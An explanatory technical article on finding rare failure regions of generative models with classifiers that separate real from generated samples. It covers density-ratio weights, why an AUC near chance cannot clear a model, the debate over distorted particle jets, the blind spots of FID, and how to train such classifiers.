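# Locating rare failure regions of generative models with density-ratio classifiers

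## What a classifier of real and generated samples measures

A generative model learns from existing examples, such as photographs, paragraphs of text or records of particle collisions, and produces new examples of the same kind. A model whose typical output is excellent can still fail on a small part of what it should cover. One way to look for such parts is to train a second program, a classifier, to tell real examples from generated ones. A short calculation converts the classifier's output into an estimate of how much more or less often the model produces a given kind of example than the real source does.

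### Samplers, densities and failure regions

Statisticians treat real examples as draws from a probability distribution. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (Lamb, 2021) explains this with human faces. The distribution covers every face that can occur in reality, and a set of recorded faces is a finite number of draws from it. The density of the real distribution at a point x is p_data(x), where x is one complete face, text or collision. Density is probability per unit of space around x, so integrating it over a region gives the share of all samples that fall there. Text is discrete, so plain probabilities replace densities, but the argument is the same. The generative model has its own distribution, p_gen, which training is meant to bring as close to p_data as possible.

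Nobody can write down p_data for faces, and p_gen often can't be computed in practice either. Many models generate samples by passing random noise through a neural network. Sampling this way is easy, but computing the probability of a particular output is hard because it requires summing over all the noise values that lead to it. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, use the term "implicit" for models that specify a procedure for producing data but no usable likelihood (the probability or density that a model assigns to given data). A language model that generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time is not implicit, because it has an exact likelihood, the product of the probabilities it assigns to successive tokens.

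To compare the two distributions one needs reference data: samples from the real source that the model is meant to imitate, held out from its training. A model that had merely memorized its training examples would look perfect beside them, hence the holding out. The quantity of interest is the density ratio, or weight,

w(x) = p_data(x) / p_gen(x).

A weight of 1 means the model produces samples like x as often as the real source does. A failure region is a part of the sample space where the model's share of samples is much larger or much smaller than the real source's.

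Suppose that one in a hundred real portraits shows a person in a hat, while the model draws a hat once in ten thousand portraits. Portraits with hats then form a missing region, which the model produces too rarely or never, and the average weight there is 100. For the opposite case, suppose that one in two hundred real restaurant reviews opens with the words "a hidden gem", and that one in ten generated reviews does. Such reviews form an overproduced region, with a weight of 0.05. Every single portrait and review could be flawless in both cases, since the fault lies in the frequencies. (Whether an output is harmful is a separate matter, because harmful outputs can be as common in the reference data as in the model's.)

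Within each source, the regions' shares add up to one, so a model that overproduces one region must underproduce elsewhere. Even when the excess is large, the shortfall may be spread too thinly to stand out in any one region. In the review example, the other reviews make up 99.5% of the reference data and 90% of the model's output, so their average weight is only about 1.1.

### From the classifier's output to the weight

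Put n_real reference samples and n_gen generated samples into one pool, and label each with its origin. Let C(x) be the probability that a pooled sample found at x is real, and let π = n_real/(n_real + n_gen) be the overall share of real samples. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a label given a sample into the probability of a sample given its label, yields

p_data(x) = C(x) · p(x) / π

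p_gen(x) = (1 − C(x)) · p(x) / (1 − π)

where p(x) is the density of the pool as a whole. When one line is divided by the other, p(x) cancels. This is the step that makes the method work, since p(x) is as hard to know as the other two densities. What remains is

w(x) = (n_gen / n_real) · C(x) / (1 − C(x)).

With equal sample sizes the first factor is 1, so that w = C/(1 − C) and C = p_data/(p_data + p_gen).

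At a point where C = 0.8, equal sample sizes give w = 0.8/0.2 = 4. Of a hundred pooled samples that look like this one, eighty are real and twenty are generated, so the real source produces them four times as often as the model does. If the pool instead contains twice as many generated samples as real ones and the classifier again gives 0.8, there are still eighty real samples to twenty generated, but the twenty came from twice as many draws. With equal numbers of draws, the model would have produced ten, so the weight is 2 × 4 = 8. A perfect model would give C = 1/3 everywhere in this pool, and the same correction gives the right weight, 2 × (1/3)/(2/3) = 1.

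The factor depends on the proportions of real and generated samples used in training. If the pool holds twice as many generated samples as real ones but each training step draws equal numbers of both, the factor is 1. Using the wrong factor multiplies every weight by the same constant. The same samples still have the most extreme weights, but an ordinary region may look like a failure.

So far C has been a true probability. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) give a short proof, for equal sample sizes, that a trained classifier should approximate it. Their training rule rewards the classifier with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. At a point where real samples have density a and generated ones have density b, the average reward for an output y is a·log(y) + b·log(1 − y). The slope is zero where a/y = b/(1 − y), which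 gives y = a/(a + b). The best possible output is therefore the proportion of real samples at that point. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan list other training rules that would work, such as the Brier score, which penalizes the squared error of the stated probability.

The last layer of an ordinary neural network usually computes an unbounded number and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. With equal sample sizes, that unbounded number is the logarithm of the weight w. *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023) obtains its density ratio this way from a simple network, using simulated data for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

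The proof assumes unlimited data and a classifier that can output any value at any point. A real network is trained on few or no samples at most points and must extrapolate from samples elsewhere. Converting C to w also magnifies small errors at the extremes. An output of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and an output of 0.999 gives a weight of 999, so an error of less than one percentage point in C can cause a tenfold error in w. Accurate weights therefore require a well-calibrated classifier, meaning one whose predicted probabilities match the observed shares of real and generated samples.

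### The ROC curve, the AUC and the best possible score

Most people who train such a classifier summarize it in one number. If we call every sample that scores above some threshold real, some fraction of the real samples will pass (the true positive rate), and so will some fraction of the generated ones (the false positive rate). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The curve rises above the diagonal when real samples pass at a higher rate than generated ones, and follows the diagonal when the score is useless and both pass at the same rate.

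The AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that the classifier ranks a random real sample above a random generated one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Das, Favaro and colleagues (2023) write it as a count over pairs in *How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks*. For example, suppose three real samples have weights 0.8, 1.5 and 4, and three generated samples have weights 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2. All three real samples outrank the generated sample at 0.5, and two outrank each of the other generated samples. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

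The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether samples are ranked by C or by w, and whether or not the sample sizes were equal. The size of the gap between two scores doesn't matter either. If the weight of 4 in the example were 4,000, the AUC would still be 7/9. This is one reason why an AUC near 0.5 cannot rule out small failure regions.

Samples are ranked by the density ratio w(x) because no other score separates real from generated samples better. This follows from the lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. For any limit on the share of generated samples accepted by mistake, the lemma shows that no rule within that limit accepts more real samples than "accept x if w(x) exceeds a threshold", with the threshold set to meet the limit. Accepting a small region of the sample space adds its probability under p_gen to the share of generated samples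 accepted, and its probability under p_data to the share of real samples accepted. The ratio of the second to the first is w, so accepting the regions with the highest w first admits the most real samples within the limit. The ROC curve of the true density ratio therefore lies on or above the curve of every other score, and no other score has a higher AUC.

*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) proves that reducing each image or text to a single number, its density ratio, preserves the overall difference between two distributions with the same support (the set of samples to which a distribution gives non-zero probability). Specifically, the φ-divergences, a broad family of distances between distributions, take the same value on the one-dimensional ratios as on the original high-dimensional samples. However, the ratios alone don't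 show which kinds of samples account for the difference. If a model underproduces portraits with hats and portraits in profile equally, both have the same ratio, and they can be told apart only by looking at the samples.

Both results hold for the true density ratio. They are not guaranteed for a classifier that misses a difference, and its AUC measures only how well that classifier separates real from generated samples.

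### Where the method comes from

Researchers converted class probabilities into density ratios before modern generative models existed. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan trace one use to 1998, in the statistics of case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not.

The use of a classifier as a general test of whether two sets of samples share a distribution goes back to Jerome Friedman's *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing* (2003). Good tests exist for samples that consist of one number each, but they lose power when each sample consists of many measurements, because any finite set of points is sparse in a high-dimensional space. Friedman proposed pooling the two sets, labeling each sample by the set it came from, training a classifier to predict the labels, and applying an ordinary one-dimensional test to the classifier's scores. He mentions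 the Mann-Whitney test as one option. Its statistic, divided by the number of pairs with one sample from each set, is the AUC.

Friedman also noted that a test can only accept or reject, and that with enough data it will nearly always reject, because two distributions are seldom exactly equal. He recommended treating a rejection as a signal to examine the data further, and suggested using decision trees, which are classifiers built from simple inequalities, to find where one density is much larger or smaller than the other. Applied to real and generated samples, this is a search for regions the model misses or overproduces, though the paper contains no experiment that carries it out.

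In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used the same classifier to train generative models, in generative adversarial networks (GANs). Two neural networks train in alternation. The discriminator learns to tell real samples from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. For a fixed generator, the ideal discriminator is C = p_data/(p_data + p_gen), which would be 1/2 everywhere if the generator matched the data perfectly. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, advise against keeping the discriminator after training to compute the weights, since it may have overfitted to particular artifacts of its generator. They recommend a new classifier, with newly generated samples and real samples that were not used to train the model.

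Lopez-Paz and Oquab did most to bring Friedman's test into machine learning. Their version splits the labelled pool in two, trains the classifier on one part and uses its accuracy on the other as the test statistic. If the two sources are identical, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on n test samples varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). At 10,000 test samples that is half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 51.5% would be unlikely to occur by chance. They also noted that the individual predictions show where two distributions differ. In one demonstration, a small network had to distinguish samples of a normal distribution from samples of a Student's t-distribution with the same mean and variance but heavier tails. Its predictions showed the clearest difference at the peaks.

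Particle physicists then studied the classifier's predictions for individual samples more closely. They use generative models to replace slow simulations, and a small error in a rare kind of collision can matter a great deal. Das and colleagues observed in 2023 that evaluations with classifiers had mostly reported a single number, such as the AUC or the accuracy, and proposed studying the whole distribution of weights. For a good model, the weights cluster around 1. Regions the model misses produce a tail of large weights, where reference samples predominate. If the model overproduces a region, the weights there form a tail towards small values, where most samples are generated. One can then select the samples in either tail and see what they have in common.

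To locate a generative model's failures, a classifier has to be more accurate than the model. For LHC collisions that leave few particles, Das and colleagues say that generative networks come within about 1% to 10% of the true density, depending on the type of network. Based on experience with similar networks, they expect a classifier to learn the density ratio to within about 0.1%. Neither figure applies to photographs or prose. Xu and colleagues have since made a similar case to statisticians, with experiments on images and gut bacteria data. They argue that all generative models of complex data are wrong to some degree, so instead of testing whether a model equals the truth, one should estimate a function that shows how it is wrong.

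### What the method requires

The classifier needs only samples from both sources. It does not need the model's likelihood, its parameters or knowledge of how it works, so someone whose only access to the model is through its outputs can apply the method. The method also requires no density models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022), on the related task of spotting inputs unlike a given data set, notes that estimating a ratio of two densities requires only a binary classifier, whereas estimating the densities themselves would require training one or two further generative models.

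A classifier is still useful when the model's likelihood is available. For a language model, one can compute p_gen for any text, but p_data is unknown, so the ratio is unknown too. In *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, a review of current practice in physics, Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) add that comparing samples reveals different failures than the likelihood does, even when both are available.

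When a model responds to prompts, we want to compare its answers x with real ones for a given prompt c. Diefenbacher and colleagues show that the same classifier can do this if it receives the prompt and answer together. It then estimates the ratio of the joint densities, p_data(x|c)·p_data(c) / (p_gen(x|c)·p_gen(c)). If both sets use the same mix of prompts, the prompt terms cancel, leaving p_data(x|c) / p_gen(x|c). If the mixes differ, the weights reflect differences in the prompts as well as in the answers.

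Reference data is the hard part to get. Physicists can generate more of it as needed by running a trusted simulator. Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that language has no equivalent, because there is no first-principles theory of text that defines accuracy. For text and images, the reference is whatever someone has collected, and every weight is relative to that choice. If the real photographs all come from one brand of camera, or the real reviews from one year, the classifier will also detect differences due to the camera or the year, and these will affect the weights as though the model had caused them.

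## Why a score near chance does not clear a model

A classifier trained to distinguish real samples from generated ones can have an AUC of just 0.505 even if the model never produces a kind of sample that makes up one in a hundred of the real ones. A score this close to chance may well mean that the model reproduces most of the reference data almost perfectly, but it doesn't rule out a rare failure like this.

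### The two-region case

Suppose a region A of the sample space contains a share a of the reference samples and a share b of the model's samples. Suppose also that inside A the two sources produce the same kinds of samples in the same proportions, and likewise outside A. The weight is then a/b inside A and (1 − a)/(1 − b) outside.

Suppose the model underproduces A, so that a is larger than b. The ideal classifier ranks every sample in A above every sample outside it, and can only guess between two samples on the same side. Now draw one real and one generated sample. With probability a(1 − b), the real one lies in A and the generated one outside, and the classifier gets the order right. With probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), both lie on the same side, which counts as half. In the remaining case the order is wrong. Adding up gives

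AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2.

If the model overproduces A, the classifier ranks the two sides in the opposite order, which swaps a and b. The best possible AUC is therefore ½ + |a − b|/2 in both cases.

If a model never produces a region that holds 1% of the real data, the classifier's score is 0.505. Only real samples from that region help the classifier, and in 99 out of 100 pairs the real sample comes from somewhere else. The table shows other cases, including the portraits with hats and the "hidden gem" reviews from above. Its last column gives the expected number of samples in the region among 10,000 real and 10,000 generated samples.

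| Region | Reference share | Model share | Weight | Best possible AUC | Real / generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing entirely | 1% | 0 | infinite | 0.505 | 100 / 0 |
| Portraits with hats | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.505 | 100 / 1 |
| Produced a hundred times too often | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.5005 | 0.1 / 10 |
| "Hidden gem" reviews | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.5475 | 50 / 1,000 |
| Half of all samples, slightly overproduced | 50% | 51% | 0.98 | 0.505 | 5,000 / 5,100 |

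The first and last rows have the same AUC, although one model has lost a whole category of output and the other has a flaw that hardly anyone would care about. The AUC depends on the difference between the shares, which is one percentage point in both rows. It is also the same whether the model is missing 1% or has a surplus of 1%. The reviews raise the AUC more because they take up a tenth of the model's output, even though their weight is less extreme than that of the region in the third row, which barely affects the AUC.

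### What a near-chance score guarantees

A low AUC does rule something out, provided that the classifier is ideal. Take any region at all, with real share a and model share b, and drop the assumption that the sources agree elsewhere. Consider a crude classifier that gives one score to every sample inside the region and another to every sample outside. The pair count above applies to it unchanged, so with the scores the right way round its AUC is ½ + |a − b|/2. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the true density ratio does at least as well as this crude score. Hence, for the ideal classifier,

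|a − b| ≤ 2·AUC − 1.

Because the inequality holds for every region, it limits the total variation between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the shares they give to any one region. If the ideal AUC is 0.505, no region's share differs by more than one percentage point. The two-region case reaches this limit exactly, so no other failure with the same total variation is harder to see in the AUC.

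This guarantee is useful for judging typical output, but it limits differences and barely constrains ratios in small regions. Under a limit of one percentage point, a region with half the real data must receive between 49% and 51% of the model's samples, so its weight must be close to 1. But the model may produce no samples at all in a region with 1% of the real data. A kind of text that makes up one in a million real samples could also make up one in a hundred generated ones, ten thousand times its real share, without breaking the limit.

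The guarantee also fails when the classifier is poor, because a low AUC may then reflect only the classifier's weakness. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with data drawn from a mixture of several Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and a single fitted Gaussian as the generative model. The best achievable accuracy, calculated from the two known densities, was 0.65. A neural network trained on too few samples had an accuracy of 0.5, and so did one with too few hidden units.

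With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance between the two distributions. An accuracy of 0.65 thus means that some region's share of the samples differed by 30 percentage points, a difference the weak classifiers missed entirely. Bischoff and colleagues add that it is tempting to accept such a result, because developers usually want a low score and can get one by putting too little effort into the classifier. Diefenbacher and colleagues likewise note in their review that an AUC near 0.5 can mean either that the model is faithful or that the classifier failed to learn the relevant differences. Small regions are especially easy to miss because they contribute little to the classifier's training loss.

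### The effect of sampling noise

Even with a perfect classifier, the AUC has to be estimated from a limited number of test samples. With n real and n generated samples, and a score that doesn't separate them, the estimate varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(6n), a standard result for the Mann-Whitney statistic. For n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.004.

The missing 1% shifts the AUC by 0.005, little more than one standard error. Two sets from the same source often produce a shift that large, so nobody would act on it. Counting the samples inside the region, however, would give about 100 real ones and no generated ones. If the two sources produced such samples equally often, the chance of all 100 being real would be less than one in 10³⁰. The 20,000 samples therefore contain overwhelming evidence of the failure, but the AUC reflects almost none of it.

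Random ordering among the ordinary samples hides the evidence. Outside the region, the real and generated samples are alike, but the network still ranks them by tiny, meaningless differences in score. Whether the real ones rank slightly higher is random, and because almost all samples are ordinary, this randomness dominates the result. The formula for the standard error includes it by assuming that no two samples have exactly the same score, which is nearly always true of a neural network's output. If the classifier instead gave every ordinary sample the same score, the standard error in this example would fall to about 0.0005, and the same shift of 0.005 would be ten standard errors.

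Collecting more samples is a slow way to detect a rare failure with the AUC. It takes about 6/(a − b)² samples of each kind for the AUC to be three standard errors from chance. That is 60,000 for the missing 1%, and about six million for the region produced a hundred times too often. Counting the real and generated samples inside the region takes far fewer. With 1,000 samples of each kind, one would expect ten real samples in the missing region and no generated ones. If real and generated samples were equally likely to fall there, the chance that all ten would be real is 1 in 1,024. When a region becomes ten times rarer, the count needs ten times as many samples, while the AUC needs a hundred times as many.

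The count has this advantage only when someone already knows which region to check. Anyone who tests thousands of candidate regions on the same samples will find lopsided counts by chance, so a region found by searching needs fresh samples to confirm it.

### A dispute over distorted jets

Particle physicists have argued over how much this weakness of the AUC matters in practice. *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics* (Kansal, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated jets, the narrow sprays of particles that often come out of collisions at the LHC, as test data. Kansal and colleagues took a set of jets as the truth and distorted copies of it in known ways, instead of training a generative model with unknown faults. They could then check which metrics detected the distortions.

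Some of the changes affected individual particles. Others affected only the distribution of jet mass. Kansal and colleagues reweighted whole jets to smear this distribution, shift it upwards or remove its high-mass tail. These reweighted sets therefore contained only realistic jets, but in the wrong proportions.

Kansal and colleagues compared classifiers with two families of distances. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) is the usual score for image generators. It passes the real and generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and summarizes the network's internal activations for each set by their mean and covariance. It then calculates the distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. The kernel Inception distance (KID) uses the same activations but compares pairs of samples using a similarity function, the kernel. It adds the average similarity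 between two real samples to the average similarity between two generated samples, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a real and a generated sample. The general name for this calculation is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For jets, Kansal and colleagues replaced the network's activations with 36 quantities that physicists already use to describe a jet's shape, and named the results the Fréchet and kernel physics distances.

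When individual particles changed, a classifier given the particles directly reached AUCs between 0.81 and 0.99. When only the jet mass changed, it reached 0.50 to 0.54, and Kansal and colleagues concluded that classifiers were insensitive to such distortions. The Fréchet distance detected all of them. The researchers recommended it for evaluating generative models in physics, together with the kernel distance and separate comparisons of individual quantities. *CaloChallenge 2022* (2024), a community comparison of fast detector simulators, later applied both distances.

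Kansal and colleagues also objected to classifier scores on principle. It is hard to tell what a neural network has based its decision on. Training is partly random, so a repeated test may give a different result. Each generative model needs its own classifier, so comparing two models' AUCs means comparing scores from different classifiers. The physics studies that had used the AUC did not report how far it would stray from 0.5 for a perfect model.

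Das and colleagues replied in 2023 with the same kind of data. They accepted that the AUC had missed the distortions and blamed the AUC, not the classifier. They considered the changes to individual particles so large that telling the sets apart was almost trivial. The changes to the jet mass were unrealistic, in their view, but a good challenge for detecting small differences. They produced three distorted sets:

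- a tail cut, which removed every jet with a mass above 0.17 in the units of the data set
- a smeared set, in which they multiplied the masses by random factors with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.25
- a shifted set, with random factors of mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.05

For each distortion, they trained a classifier on 100,000 distorted and 100,000 undistorted jets, with another 50,000 of each for validation. Because results vary between training runs when two sets are this similar, they trained the network five times, kept the five versions with the lowest validation loss from each run, and combined the 25 outputs. They repeated the whole procedure to check that the result was stable, and confirmed that the combined classifier was well calibrated.

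| Change to the jet mass | AUC in Kansal and colleagues | Fréchet distance, significance | Kernel distance, significance | AUC in Das and colleagues | Weights in Das and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail removed | 0.50 | 66 | 6 | 0.495 | long tail of large weights, reference jets only |
| Smeared | 0.52 | 580 | 30 | 0.522 | long tail of small weights |
| Shifted | 0.54 | 760 | 170 | 0.543 | mild tails on both sides |

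The significance in the table is the distance's increase over its value for undistorted jets, in units of the measurement error for undistorted jets.

The tail cut is a controlled example of the two-region case. If ε is the share of jets removed, then a = ε and b = 0. The ideal weight is 1 − ε for every remaining jet and infinite for the missing ones, and the ideal AUC is ½ + ε/2. Das and colleagues measured 0.495, slightly below chance. An ideal classifier's true AUC is never below 0.5, so the trained classifier lost more by misordering the ordinary jets than it gained on the missing ones. Nearly all jets had weights close to 1, but a thin tail of larger weights contained only jets from the reference set. Das and colleagues still found the jets from the high-mass tail by selecting those with weights above 1.05.

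In this experiment, the learned weights located the failure but greatly understated its severity. Their plotted tail extends only to about 1.8, although the ideal weight of a missing jet is infinite. The model produced no high-mass jets, but a reader who took the weights literally would conclude that it produced them a little too rarely.

In the smeared set, selecting jets with small weights revealed the surplus of distorted jets at both ends of the mass distribution. In the shifted set, the two tails of the weight distribution contained jets from opposite ends of the mass distribution. Das and colleagues used these results to argue for examining the weights instead of the AUC, which they called a "terrible metric" for the quality of a generative model.

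Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Kansal and colleagues expressed the distances in multiples of their measurement error but left the AUC as a raw number, and 0.54 looks small next to a significance of 760. With 50,000 jets of each kind, the AUC's standard error at chance is about 0.002, so the values of 0.522 and 0.543 would lie roughly 12 and 24 standard errors above 0.5. Reporting the AUC with its standard error would have clearly revealed the smearing and the shift, though by a smaller margin than the Fréchet distance. Only the tail cut, the one rare failure among the three, does not show up in the AUC.

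On the tail cut, the evidence for the weights is good but less complete than the reply suggests. Das and colleagues showed that the weights identified the right jets in an experiment where they already knew which jets those were. They did not calculate a significance for the weight tail to compare with the Fréchet distance's 66, so their claim that the weights are the more sensitive probe is based only on the plots. Tails alone do not prove a failure either, because an overfitted classifier can produce them from two identical sources while its AUC stays at 0.5. The weights do have one clear advantage over the Fréchet distance, which does not indicate which jets are at fault, however large it is.

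A generative model with faults of its own gave a similar result. *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* treats two samples as equivalent when the AUC is 0.5, and its best model scored very close to 0.5. Even so, the events with extreme density ratios deviated from the simulation, mostly in the sparsely populated tails of the measured quantities.

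### Why other single numbers share the weakness

The Fréchet distance did detect the missing tail, but replacing the AUC with a better summary works for only some rare failures, and the two-region case shows why.

Let m_A be the average of some set of features over the samples in region A, and m_R the average over the rest. The mean of the reference data is a·m_A + (1 − a)·m_R and that of the model is b·m_A + (1 − b)·m_R, so the two means differ by (a − b)(m_A − m_R). The Fréchet distance, in the squared form that people usually report, contains the squared length of this difference:

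(a − b)² · ‖m_A − m_R‖².

The covariances add another term. For any kernel, the kernel distance is exactly (a − b)² times the kernel distance between the samples in A and the rest.

So these distances also depend on the difference between the shares, which enters as a square. For a missing 1%, this first factor is one ten-thousandth. The second factor can compensate, because it is large when the region lies far from everything else in the chosen features. The Fréchet distance probably did well on the tail cut because jets of extreme mass are outliers in quantities that describe a jet's shape. A missing kind of sample that resembles the others in the chosen features would barely change the distance. Bischoff and colleagues note a more basic limit for image metrics. The network that computes the features can map different images to the same values, so two sets of images may agree in every feature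 and still differ.

The Fréchet distance can also miss differences in shape between distributions, because it uses only their means and covariances. In preliminary tests, Kansal and colleagues compared a two-dimensional Gaussian with two mixtures of Gaussians that had the same mean and covariance but visibly different shapes. The Fréchet distance showed no significant difference for either mixture. The kernel distance distinguished the mixtures from the Gaussian only after they replaced the KID's third-order kernel with a fourth-order one. They therefore recommended a set of complementary metrics.

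*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) gives an extreme example of this blind spot. Chen started from images of random noise and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The images still looked like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a set of real photographs held out from the reference (lower is better). The real photographs scored so badly because each set had only 512 images, and FID is inflated when samples are few. An ordinary generative model is unlikely to produce such images by accident, since Chen optimized them for this purpose. The result still shows that a good FID is compatible with complete failure, not only with failure in a rare region.

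Chen also points out that swapping the real and generated sets does not change FID or KID, so neither shows whether a model's samples vary too little, as when the model has lost part of its range, or too much. His proposed replacement combines six statistics into one score, adds a test of whether the two sets differ, and reports the direction of a change in spread when it can determine one. It covers more kinds of failure than FID, but it still describes the two sets as wholes and does not identify the samples responsible.

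Some summaries, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference data to the model, do not depend on differences in share. This divergence is the average of log w over the real samples, and it becomes infinite if the model never produces a region that exists in the data, so in principle it would expose any missing region, however small. But as Kansal and colleagues point out, estimating such divergences from samples is generally intractable in high dimensions, because it requires dividing the space into cells, whose number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An estimate made with a classifier also contains the classifier's errors, which are worst where the weights are extreme.

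Diefenbacher and colleagues say the main limitation of all global metrics is their lack of local sensitivity. They still see uses for these metrics. Kernel distances, for instance, have well-understood error estimates, which makes them suitable for quickly testing whether two sets differ at all. One can also calculate any of these metrics within a part of the sample space, where ordinary samples would no longer dilute a rare failure. But someone has to choose that part in advance by setting limits on particular features, and the result depends on guessing the right ones.

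## Training a classifier that can see a rare region

A classifier can find a region that nobody thought to check, but only if the training data contain enough examples from it and the training objective sufficiently rewards learning them. When the region holds one sample in a thousand, default settings may meet neither condition.

### Choosing and cleaning the samples

Missing regions look less severe when the reference data includes examples that the generative model trained on, so holding that data out of training matters here. Das and colleagues used the training data as their reference when they examined models of particle showers in a detector and of whole collisions. This comparison favoured the models, so it doesn't cast doubt on the missing regions they found, but it may have hidden others.

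The two sets also shouldn't differ in ways unrelated to the model. Photographs usually have traces of JPEG compression, while generated images may not. Generated texts may stop at a length limit, and generated measurements may have seven decimal places where the real ones have two. If such a difference is enough to tell the real sample from the generated one in nearly every pair, learning a rare region as well barely improves the classifier.

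Very slight differences are enough to tell two sources apart if they occur in every measurement. Suppose each measurement in a sample follows a bell curve, and the two sources' means differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best possible accuracy is 55% with one measurement per sample and 89% with a hundred independent measurements. Bischoff and colleagues show the same effect with trained classifiers.

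The remedy is to process both sets identically, by saving all images at the same size and compression, cutting all texts to the same length, and rounding all numbers to the same precision. This cannot create a false difference. Samples that become identical share one weight, the average of w over the model's samples among them, and this averaging can hide a real failure. For example, cutting every text at 200 words makes it impossible to detect that the model's texts are too long, so it is worth comparing lengths first.

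### How many samples a rare region supplies

If a region makes up 0.1% of the reference data, about 10 of 10,000 reference samples will come from it, or 100 of 100,000. These must be split between training and testing. If half go to training, a set of 10,000 gives the classifier about five examples to learn from. A set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples from the region, in which case no classifier can detect that the model misses it.

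Real applications span this range. The largest training set used by Das and colleagues, for collisions with one jet, had 2.7 million samples. They trained their shower classifier on 60,000, so a region of 0.1% would have supplied at most about 60 real showers. *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios* (Awaya, Xu and Ma, 2025) compared models of gut bacteria with 411 held-out real samples, which would probably include none from a region that rare.

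Overproduced regions are easier to study than missing ones because more samples can always be generated, while the supply of real ones is limited. Generating ten times as many samples yields about ten times as many examples of an overproduced region. The examples of a missing region are real samples without generated counterparts, so generating more does not add to them. Extra generated samples only help to show how completely the region is missing. If none of 100,000 generated samples falls in the region, it makes up less than about 0.003% of the model's output, with 95% confidence. If none of a million does, the limit drops to about 0.0003%.

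Even for an overproduced region, the real data limit how precisely one can estimate the weight. For example, the region in the earlier table holds 0.001% of the real data and 0.1% of the model's output. A set of 10,000 reference samples will probably contain none from this region, which only shows that the real share is below about 0.03%. The weight could be as high as 0.3, although its true value is 0.01.

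If a region contains k_real real and k_gen generated samples, the standard error of log w is about √(1/k_real + 1/k_gen). With ten of each, it is 0.45. Raising the generated count from ten to a thousand reduces it only to 0.32. The Bayesian version of Awaya and colleagues' method accounts for this limit by taking its effective sample size from the smaller set. In their tests, its error bars were about as reliable with 500 samples in one set and 4,500 in the other as with 500 in each.

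### Prompts and other conditions

A classifier that receives the prompt and answer together can estimate the weight of an answer x given the prompt c, because w(x|c) = p_data(x, c) / p_gen(x, c) when the real and generated sets have the same mix of prompts. The simplest way to meet this condition is to give the model exactly the prompts from the reference set. Both answers to a prompt should then go into the same split, either training or test. If the real answer is in the training set and the generated one is in the test set, a flexible network can memorize the prompt as a sign of a real answer and will then misclassify the generated one.

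Suppose instead that legal questions make up 2% of the reference prompts but 4% of those given to the model. Every legal answer then gets half its proper weight, however good it is. Training a second classifier on the prompts alone and dividing the original weights by its weights corrects this, but adds the second classifier's errors. Leaving the prompts out of the original classifier's input could hide mismatches between prompts and answers. A model that describes Cairo's weather when asked about Oslo, and Oslo's when asked about Cairo, could still produce the right overall mix of answers.

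The identity holds for any mix of prompts that both sets share, so changing the mix can make some rare failures common in the training data. Suppose 1% of prompts are in Icelandic, and the model never gives a kind of answer that makes up 10% of the real replies to them. These answers account for 0.1% of all real prompt-answer pairs. If half the prompts in each set are Icelandic, that share rises to 5%, while w(x|c) stays the same. But this only works if someone already suspects the Icelandic prompts and can collect enough real replies to them.

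### Inputs and architecture

Raw data contain every difference between the two sources, so an ideal classifier would do best with them. A real classifier must learn from limited samples which aspects of the data matter. Extracted features, such as the activations of a pre-trained image network, reduce that work, but they can make different samples indistinguishable, so that all of them get the same average weight. In the portrait example, 1% of real portraits and 0.01% of generated ones show a hat. If the features cannot distinguish hats from a dark hairstyle that appears in 20% of both sets, portraits with hats get a weight of 21/20.01, or about 1.05, instead of 100.

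Some classifiers need extracted features anyway. Awaya and colleagues say their method, which combines many small decision trees, generally performs poorly with more than a few hundred input variables. They suggest using features from a neural network in that case.

Das and colleagues gave their classifier the original inputs plus a few quantities that their generative model tended to get wrong. The model produced collisions with one to three jets and a Z boson, a particle that decays here into two muons. It blurred the narrow peak in the mass of the muon pair and the distribution of angular distances between jets, so they added this mass and these distances. They replaced each distance by its inverse, with a cutoff, to emphasize small distances.

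Both quantities can be computed from the momenta the classifier already had, so they would not help an ideal classifier, but a real network would have to learn the formulas from examples. A failure in a narrow range of jet distances is also easier to learn when the distance is itself an input than when the network has to compute it from several others. Adding these inputs is sensible, but Das and colleagues give no results without them, so it is unclear how much they help.

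Scaling matters as well. For the showers, Das and colleagues used unnormalized energies because that classifier seemed better calibrated and less prone to overfitting.

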